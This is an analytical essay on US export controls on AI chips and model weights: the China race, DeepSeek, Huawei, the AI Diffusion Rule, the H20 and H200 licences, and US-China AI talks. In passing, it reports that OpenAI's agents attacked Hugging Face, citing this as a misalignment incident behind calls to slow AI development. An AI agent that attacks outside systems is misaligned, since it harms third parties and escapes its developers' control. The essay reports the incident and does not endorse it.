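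*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call for a slowdown, models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed. The danger grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and going slowly are equilibria. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour going slowly, but the racing equilibrium persists even when safety research advances almost as fast as full-speed development. When both are equilibria, each firm's choice depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Export controls might therefore affect the race by signalling American intentions as well as by blocking chips.

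### DeepSeek as evidence

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the best American models on some tasks. DeepSeek said training V3 cost about $6 million and used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which had slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 rule. Critics of the controls concluded that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more inventive.

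Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Matching a year-old American model should therefore cost about a quarter as much as the original did. V3 was about a factor of two worse than those models, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal progress. He thought V3's real achievement was engineering efficiency, including a better way to run only part of the network on each token. He judged V3's performance close to that of American models seven to ten months older.

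He also cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the largest American companies had only two or three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than those companies, so the controls were not the main cause of its innovations.

This counters the charge that the controls backfired, but if DeepSeek was hardly short of chips, the controls had not yet slowed it much either. Amodei answers that they were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions, and smuggling $100 billion worth of chips is far harder than smuggling $1 billion worth.

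DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. That supports the view that the controls hurt the company, although a shortage of chips can also make a company more inventive.

More efficient methods need not narrow the gap between the United States and China. DeepSeek published many of its techniques, and Amodei expected American laboratories to adopt them and spend the savings on better models. If a method halves the computing power a model needs and both countries use it, their relative position stays the same, but both reach dangerous abilities sooner. To the extent that chip shortages led to such methods, the controls could speed up the race without changing who is ahead.

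### Huawei and China's own chips

The evidence about Huawei depends on whether one counts chips or total processing performance. Huawei's reported shipments of AI chips in China rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures are compatible because Huawei's chips are weaker and Nvidia is growing too. Each figure suits the position of its source, since the shipment figures come from a columnist who opposes new controls and the comparison with Nvidia comes from a company that wants them.

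Huawei is also looking for customers abroad. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* that there were no noteworthy clusters of Huawei's AI chips outside China. By September 2026, Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and Washington was scrambling to make a counteroffer, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

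It is unclear how much the controls contributed to China's push for self-sufficiency in chips. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before 2022. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's move to self-sufficiency. But a domestic chip industry also needs customers, and Nvidia's restricted supply must have sent some buyers to Huawei.

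Chip controls cause a shortage that slows China's AI development immediately, while any push they give China to build its own chip industry takes years to have an effect. The case for controls therefore depends on when the most dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028, and if that is right, it matters little whether China's chip industry catches up in 2035. Someone who expects such systems in the 2040s should worry much more that controls could create a competitor the United States cannot restrict.

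### Leaks and the gap between the models

Chinese developers also get access to restricted chips despite the controls. Smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power. Anthropic lists other cases, including charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic treats these gaps as a reason to tighten the rules. Because of them, China's progress so far doesn't show what well-enforced controls would do.

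ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones in late 2026. Amodei estimated a gap of seven to ten months for DeepSeek's V3, but he was comparing one company's model with a few American ones, so the two figures do not establish a trend. NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap. After four years of controls, the American lead is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

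Chinese AI laboratories rely partly on discoveries made elsewhere, and ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. They distill American models, copy methods that others have already shown to work, read researchers' blog posts and sometimes benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

A rough calculation gives about the same answer. The United States has about five times as much frontier AI computing power as China. If methods really become four times more efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, a fivefold shortage is worth

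ln 5 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.16 years,

or about 14 months. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation ignores growth in the number of chips and treats each country as one laboratory. Still, it suggests that the shortage of chips does hold China back, and that following the Americans makes up about half of the difference. Further chip controls would then widen the lead less than their supporters might expect, unless American companies also became harder to follow.

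There is much less evidence about whether the controls make anyone less careful. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This is a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but it does not show whether those laboratories would test more if they had more chips.

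### Keeping China dependent on American chips

The Trump administration has cited the fear of Chinese self-sufficiency as a reason to sell advanced chips to China. Led by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, it argued that the sales discourage Huawei and other competitors from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump's green light for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire* (2026). In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure because they had energised Chinese companies.

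The administration formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026. Pottinger told a congressional hearing that it was a "fantasy" to think the sales would discourage Chinese competitors, and that the chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization". In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), Amodei said of the sales, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." The comparison is strained, since most buyers want chips for ordinary business. Chhabra (2025) was more measured in Senate testimony for Anthropic, calling access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

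The dependence argument works only if China buys the chips and therefore spends less on its own. Beijing has resisted even buying them. In the week of the approval, Chinese customs authorities told their agents that H200s were not allowed into the country, and in September NDTV reported that Beijing had avoided the chips to develop its own industry. A few shipments have gone through, but Beijing does not seem content to depend on a foreign supplier.

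That evidence undermines Sacks's case for selling, but it also fits the argument by critics of the controls that earlier restrictions taught Beijing not to rely on American chips. It is risky to depend on a supplier whose government bans a product, licenses it and might ban it again. Keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips might have been a workable aim before 2022, when they had less reason to expect a cutoff.

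Selling chips to keep China dependent gives the United States leverage only if it can credibly threaten to stop, and each time it carries out the threat, China has more reason to become independent. Meanwhile, China can keep training models on the chips it has already bought. In the race model, selling chips gives up some of the American lead now in the hope of losing less of it later, and perhaps of reducing enmity. Nobody has shown that these benefits are large enough to outweigh the initial loss.

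### The comparison with satellites

Critics of the controls often cite the satellite export rules of 1998. That year, after reports that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used the annual defence bill to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the measure, regrets the result in his Townhall column. Foreign manufacturers built supply chains without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of American export rules. By the time Congress reformed the law, nearly 15 years later, the Defense and State Departments had concluded that it was harming American industry and national security.

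The comparison fits one part of the chip dispute well. If controls make foreign customers worry about getting American approval, those customers will look for suppliers who don't need it. Tiahrt also has a good point about putting controls into law. A president can relax an agency's rule when it stops working, but reforming the satellite controls took another act of Congress. Congress is now considering chip restrictions in the same kind of bill.

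The comparison with satellite export controls is weaker in other respects. Foreign satellite makers could design satellites without American components, but advanced chip factories can't easily do without American tools, and Japan and the Netherlands restrict theirs too. The timescale may also be different. A policy that damages an industry over 15 years could still be worth having if the crucial period for AI lasts five.

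Tiahrt judges the satellite controls mainly by what happened to American companies and does not say whether the controls kept rocket technology from China, which was their purpose. A policy can hurt domestic companies and still protect security, so the case is better evidence of the harm export controls do to those companies than of whether the controls work. It is not evidence of whether the leader in a race uses its advantage to be careful.

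### Did American laboratories spend their lead?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Supporters of chip controls hope for roughly this outcome, because holding Mythos back would have achieved little if a Chinese company had already published an equally capable open model.

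In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress across the industry. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei proposed first giving outside evaluators permanent access to each company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

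He said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, not because of a comfortable lead over China. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. But *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he does think the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. On this evidence, a lead allows a laboratory to be cautious, but the laboratory needs another reason, such as an accident, to want to be.

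Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and the evaluators had begun work by November. Evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, but they can check whether it keeps a promise to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training.

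President Trump opposed calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its lead because "whoever wins AI wins". This is a serious problem for the claim that a secure leader can be cautious, since a government that sees the lead as the prize is never far enough ahead to relax. Amodei comes close to the same problem when he repeats Jake Sullivan's goal of a lead "as large as possible". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which abilities the United States must lead on, by how much and for how long. Neither Trump nor Amodei has given a precise answer.

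ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that American companies could slow down more than they think. If they delayed the release of new models by six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power American companies may use would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it, because each further improvement takes many times more computing power and China is short of chips. If this is right, chip controls help American companies slow down without losing as much of their lead. But delaying releases mainly reduces misuse by customers, and does much less about misalignment inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began.

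### The US-China dialogue

Chip controls have not stopped the United States and China from agreeing on some AI issues. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue".

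According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had been established. The report adds that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

So chip controls do not prevent all cooperation. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in 2024, when the controls were already in force. Amodei, who wants both tighter controls and cooperation, applauded the new channel.

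This is a rather easy test, however, because the agreement came after Washington had relaxed its rules on the H200 chip and while it was holding off on harsher measures against smuggling. Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the AI talks were only one part of a wider settlement that included tariff cuts and a trade council. Beijing may have accepted the talks because of the other terms, or because the pressure on chips had eased.

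The commitments are also modest, and neither the US nor China has promised to slow AI development or limit its models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expects an alert if, for instance, an autonomous agent breaks into computers in the other country. But each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on.

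In the Armstrong model, teams that know each other's capabilities usually take more risks than teams that don't, because a close race is more dangerous when everyone knows it is close. In such talks, a warning about a runaway agent would reveal little about who is ahead, but detailed test results could reveal a lot. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that trust reduces enmity and that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The safest thing to share is probably the method for testing a model rather than the results.

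Anthropic thinks deeper cooperation with China is most likely when the United States is far ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, lends support to this view when he says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. But a country that is far behind also has a reason to refuse limits, since they would make its inferior position permanent. If China were far behind, it might agree to share incident reports but still reject a freeze.

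The language of American policy may matter separately from the controls. In his letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though the study did not cover political leaders. He would talk more about what both countries stand to lose. If he is right, Washington could make China a little less hostile without giving up any of its lead in chips.

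Congress may soon write stricter chip controls into law, and Beijing has already objected. If the incident channel works and the talks continue after such a law passes, that will be better evidence that controls and cooperation are compatible than an agreement reached while Washington was loosening its rules.

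## The AI Diffusion Rule and control over other countries' computing

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 were mainly about China. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration extended them worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and who could hold the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS wanted to keep the chips and weights away from people who would misuse them, but many of the affected countries thought Washington was taking control of their AI industries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though several of the rule's ideas came back in 2026.

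### Quotas and approved companies

An exporter would have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign country, unless one of the rule's exceptions applied. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule, so the requirement covered chips that a Taiwanese factory shipped straight to Malaysia. The buyer's chances depended on its location and on where its parent company had its headquarters:

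- Companies from 18 partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy unlimited chips for use in those places without a licence.
- BIS would normally refuse sales to China, Russia and about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies from those countries anywhere in the world.
- All other countries, among them India, Israel, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies, formed a middle group with quotas.

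Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The quota did not depend on a country's size, so India had the same quota as Luxembourg. A government could double its quota by giving Washington security assurances. BIS would normally grant licences until the quota ran out and then refuse them.

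Buyers could also get chips outside the quota. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for a university or a hospital group. Subsidiaries shared their parent company's allowance, so a large company could not get more by ordering through several of them. Larger buyers could apply for approved status, either universal or national.

Universal status was open to companies from the United States and the partner countries. A cloud company that obtained it could build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without separate licences. It could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. National status was also open to companies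 from the middle group, but it covered only one country at a time and limited the computing power a company could put there, with the limit rising each quarter.

The table converts the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) into H100 chips, at 15,832 TPP each.

| How a middle-group country could get chips | Limit | Approximate number of H100s | Counts against the country's quota |
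|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per customer a year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licences, after government assurances | 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 | Yes |
| National status | 633 million TPP per company in early 2025, 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Universal status | 7% of the company's own total | 70,000 for a company with a million | No |

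The quota therefore capped only what companies without approved status could buy, not a country's total computing power. One approved national company could eventually hold more than six times the quota.

BIS attached many conditions to its approval. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The company had to be free of ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, stop depending on advanced Chinese chips, and account for its own chips twice a year. The company also needed permission to train a closed model with 10^26 FLOP or more outside the partner countries, or for a customer from outside them. Running finished models for foreign customers remained legal.

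### Closed weights and published weights

The training condition was linked to a new export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in SB 1047. No existing model was affected, since Perkins Coie estimated that the most advanced ones had used about half that much compute. Companies from partner countries could hold controlled weights outside the embargoed countries if they stored them securely. BIS would normally refuse to let anyone else have them. The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export rules.

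The control was a precaution against misuse. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that anyone who obtained the weights could use the model without its developer's restrictions.

The rule did not cover published model weights, however much compute was used in training. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives the legal reason, which is that American export regulations do not apply to published technology. The exclusion was also consistent with NTIA's advice six months earlier not to restrict open models for the time being.

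The drafters applied similar reasoning to closed models. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt, because stealing it would give a hostile government little it could not already download. A closed model built on an open one was controlled only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and more than a quarter of the total training compute.

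The rule treated closed weights as dangerous only to the extent that they were more capable than open ones. It applied NTIA's marginal-risk test to export controls. BIS would normally have refused an American laboratory a licence to send a controlled model to one Indian company, but the laboratory could have published the same model for everybody, including that company and the Chinese army. Closed models of similar ability would then also have been exempt from the control.

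Commercial interest would have kept most laboratories from publishing their best models, but it would not have prevented theft. The rule therefore relied on open models staying well behind closed ones. If Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in 2026 is right, the control would have protected a lead of only a few months, and any company, including a Chinese one, could have shortened that lead by publishing a strong model.

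The exclusion also gave companies in the middle group a reason to publish their model weights. A national quota of 50,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. A Brazilian company that trained a closed model this way would have needed American permission to send the weights abroad or pass them to another company in Brazil, but it could have published them without permission. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called open-source development an "escape hatch" for such countries. A rule meant to limit misuse could therefore have increased the number of powerful models freely available.

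### Whose veto?

In its case for the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that better models would help malicious people with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also said that the world could not get the full benefit of AI unless allies and partners took part. Supporters wanted to limit misuse while sharing the benefits by keeping frontier computing in countries, or at least in data centers, where chips would not go missing and spies could not easily copy model weights.

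Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and many of the countries in the middle group objected. The chipmakers argued that the limits could push those countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had made some 120 countries doubt whether America would be a reliable supplier. The Cato Institute argued in a comment that American companies need customers around the world because customers' use of a model provides data to improve it.

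The European Commission complained that the rule divided the EU. Only ten of the 27 member states were partners, so a French company could buy unlimited chips while a Polish one faced a quota. This is hard to defend on security grounds, because the rule relied on a country's partner status without anyone having measured how secure its companies were. The French company could install chips without meeting the standards for approved data centres, even if it guarded them worse than the Polish one did.

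The charge that the rule gave Washington a veto over other countries' development has considerable merit. American officials would have issued the licences, reviewed the quotas each year and decided which companies deserved approval. They could also have withdrawn that approval if an agreement with the host government broke down. A country with enough chips for its hospitals and banks might still have needed American permission for one of its approved companies to train a frontier model at home.

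The related charge that the rule gave a few American cloud companies a veto is weaker, but the rule did favour them. Companies from partner countries could also obtain universal status, but few outside the United States were large enough to make much use of it. An American company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in the Emirates, more than the country's whole basic quota. A local competitor with national status could eventually have bought more, but it would have needed new approval for every other country it entered. It would also have had to give the US government a list of its customers, which the rule did not require of companies with universal status.

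Supporters could reply that a country with no approved company of its own would at least get modern data centres, and that ordinary buyers could ignore most of the rule. Microsoft's opposition suggests that the large cloud companies did not think the rule helped them, perhaps because the 7% and 25% limits restricted them as well. But as with SB 1047, a company may dislike a rule that hurts its competitors more.

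Nobody enforced the rule, so it is uncertain whether the middle group would have turned to China. Huawei had few AI chips to sell abroad in early 2025. CSIS expected a slower shift, in which governments would build modest AI industries of their own that depended less on American suppliers. The condition on Chinese chips might have sped up this shift by making companies choose between the United States and China.

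Misalignment hardly came up in the dispute. An exception was *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, a comment from MIRI, a research institute that worries about AI escaping human control. MIRI connected the rule to a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. A government enforcing such a pause would need to know where the world's chips were, and the twice-yearly reports from approved companies would have provided some of that information. The reports would also have made it easier for that government to decide who else could develop AI.

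### From quotas to separate deals

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind it. Its reasons included the burden on American companies and, according to the law firm O'Melveny, damage to relations with countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week.

Abandoning the rule affected countries differently. Poland could again buy chips without a quota, but exporters still needed a licence to sell them to most of the Middle East under older rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* points out. BIS also warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export law, so Washington was still trying to influence what other countries bought.

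The administration negotiated with Gulf states country by country. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run data centres. That November, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The National Law Review estimates that generation at 54,000 TPP per chip, which puts each company's limit at about 1.9 billion TPP. That is more than twice the old quota for a whole country, and almost exactly what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed one approved national company in early 2026.

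The Gulf companies therefore got about as many chips as the old rule might have allowed them, under similar conditions, but the way countries qualified had changed. Under the Diffusion Rule, any government could read the quotas and requirements in advance. In separate negotiations, the result depends more on what a country can offer Washington, which helps rich countries and those with something to trade. Some countries got more chips, but the American veto that critics had feared remained wherever exports still needed a licence.

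In July 2025, Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign customers, including chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing, though they must still comply with export controls. The programme addresses the complaint that America was unwilling to supply other countries, but a ministry that buys chips, models and software as one American package may find it harder to change suppliers later than one that buys only chips.

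### What came back in 2026

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in a new rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. It released the text on 16 November 2026 and planned to publish it on 19 November, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Part of the new rule revives control by country, without quotas. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will reach prohibited users, and the government can add more countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement does not apply if the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Diffusion Rule had let British and Japanese companies, as well as American ones,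 apply for universal status. Critics had attacked that rule for favouring American cloud companies, but the new exemption favours them more clearly in these five countries, although it affects far fewer places.

The Diffusion Rule had also suggested that companies with national status could show that their chips had not left the country by using ping times, which measure how long a nearby server waits for a chip's reply. Congress later considered the idea of checking chips' locations.

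Export controls on closed models returned in a stricter form in June 2026, with the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. The order also covered a second model, Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, a journal of national-security law, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. The Diffusion Rule had controlled the weights but let customers use a model over the internet, whereas this order cut off foreign customers.

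The day after the order, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could use them. Lawfare describes this as the market's reply. Z.ai must have trained the model before it knew of the order, so the order could have affected only the timing of the release and the advertising. Still, the order gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off.

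## Selling H20 and H200 chips to China under licence

After abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated chip sales to the Gulf deal by deal and handled sales to China in much the same way. In 2025 it stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then agreed to license the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power. Very few H200s have reached China, but the decisions still matter because they gave the president, and Nvidia through its access to him, a great deal of influence over what China could buy. Congress is now trying to limit that influence.

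### The H20 ban and the 15% deal

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 thresholds, and US officials restricted it without changing them. On 9 April 2025 they told the company it now needed a licence to send H20s to China. Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* reports that they feared the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* connects this fear to the H20's fast links. Link speed had not been part of BIS's general test since 2023. Nellis and Freifeld also report that AMD's MI308 faced the same restriction.

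Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. It could not easily sell the chips elsewhere because customers outside China could buy much faster ones.

In late July, officials began reviewing applications for H20 licences. That summer, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. KRDO called the deal "an unprecedented quid pro quo" and traced it to a meeting between President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent soon presented the deal as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

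No regulation set out the 15% payment. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in late August, Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. It told investors that officials had only expressed an "expectation" of payment. In a filing, it warned that a request for a percentage of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay.

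By then Beijing was asking whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, according to South China Morning Post's *Nvidia shares slip in after-hours trading as China market prospects remain uncertain* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. It thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if tensions eased. TrendForce reports that it sold about $50 million worth, 15% of which is $7.5 million.

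### How much more powerful the H200 is

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips, with 25% going to the US government. He said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

Licensing the H200 was a much larger concession than licensing the H20, because the H200 calculates as fast as the long-restricted H100 and has more and faster memory. The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H200's.

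| Chip | TPP | Compared with the H20 | Memory speed (GB/s) | Licence policy for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 1 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 6.7 times | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 8.8 times | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 15 times | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

A buyer would need 15 H20s to match the peak speed of one B200, but only two or three H200s. More chips use more electricity and take more work to connect, so H200s would still be worse than B200s for training a large model. But a Chinese laboratory with enough money and electricity could make up most of the difference by buying more H200s.

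### The conditions of the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the conditions for these sales. Officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot design a new chip to fit just under the limits.

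An independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips in each shipment perform no better than the licence application states. It may test a sample of the chips, and it must have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. Testing should catch a seller that understates a chip's power, but it does not control how the buyer uses the chip.

The volume cap limits exports of each chip to China and Macau to 50% of what American customers have received, measured in total TPP. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could sell China 500,000. The count begins when the chip first went on sale, so past American sales raise the number that can be sold to China now. Each model has its own allowance, regardless of which chips China already owns. The cap applies only to chips less advanced than the best available. If it applied to every generation, it would erode America's fivefold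 lead in frontier computing power.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, taking normal waiting times into account, and will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The capacity condition is hard to assess. It is easy to meet when factories have spare capacity, but when they are full, almost any chip made for China takes a place that an American order could have had, so a strict reading would block most exports.

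The licence conditions require the Chinese buyer to describe its physical security and know-your-customer procedures, and the exporter to list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the customer checks "significant", according to Telegraph India. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, objected that the checks depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their own customers.

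Under one of these conditions, a buyer that rents out computing power must not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which rents out computing power and publishes the Qwen models, from publishing a Qwen model trained on licensed H200s, since publishing the weights gives them to everybody. BIS may not have intended this. It did not mention open models in the rule, and a year earlier it had deliberately excluded published weights from the Diffusion Rule.

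The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not have remote access to them. BIS did not explain in the January rule why assurances about civilian use, which it had distrusted in 2022, had become more reliable.

The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), exports from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' facilities abroad still face a presumption of denial. Alibaba could therefore hope to get H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou, but not for one in Kuala Lumpur.

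The rule does not include the 25% payment, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips within the same performance thresholds. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, and the rule requires the chips to pass through the United States for testing before they go to China. The government can therefore charge its share when they enter. This is probably easier to defend in court than the 15% deal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

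### Many approvals and few shipments

Chinese customs officials blocked the H200 the week the rule came out. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted that even Sacks, who had argued for the sales, said China was "rejecting" the chip.

Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had nevertheless approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China by 11 May, according to licensing records that Mast released in November 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from BIS's definition of a military user. The New York Times also found approvals for firms with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's armed forces.

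None of the 880,000 chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. By November Nvidia had stopped its H200 shipments. It still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

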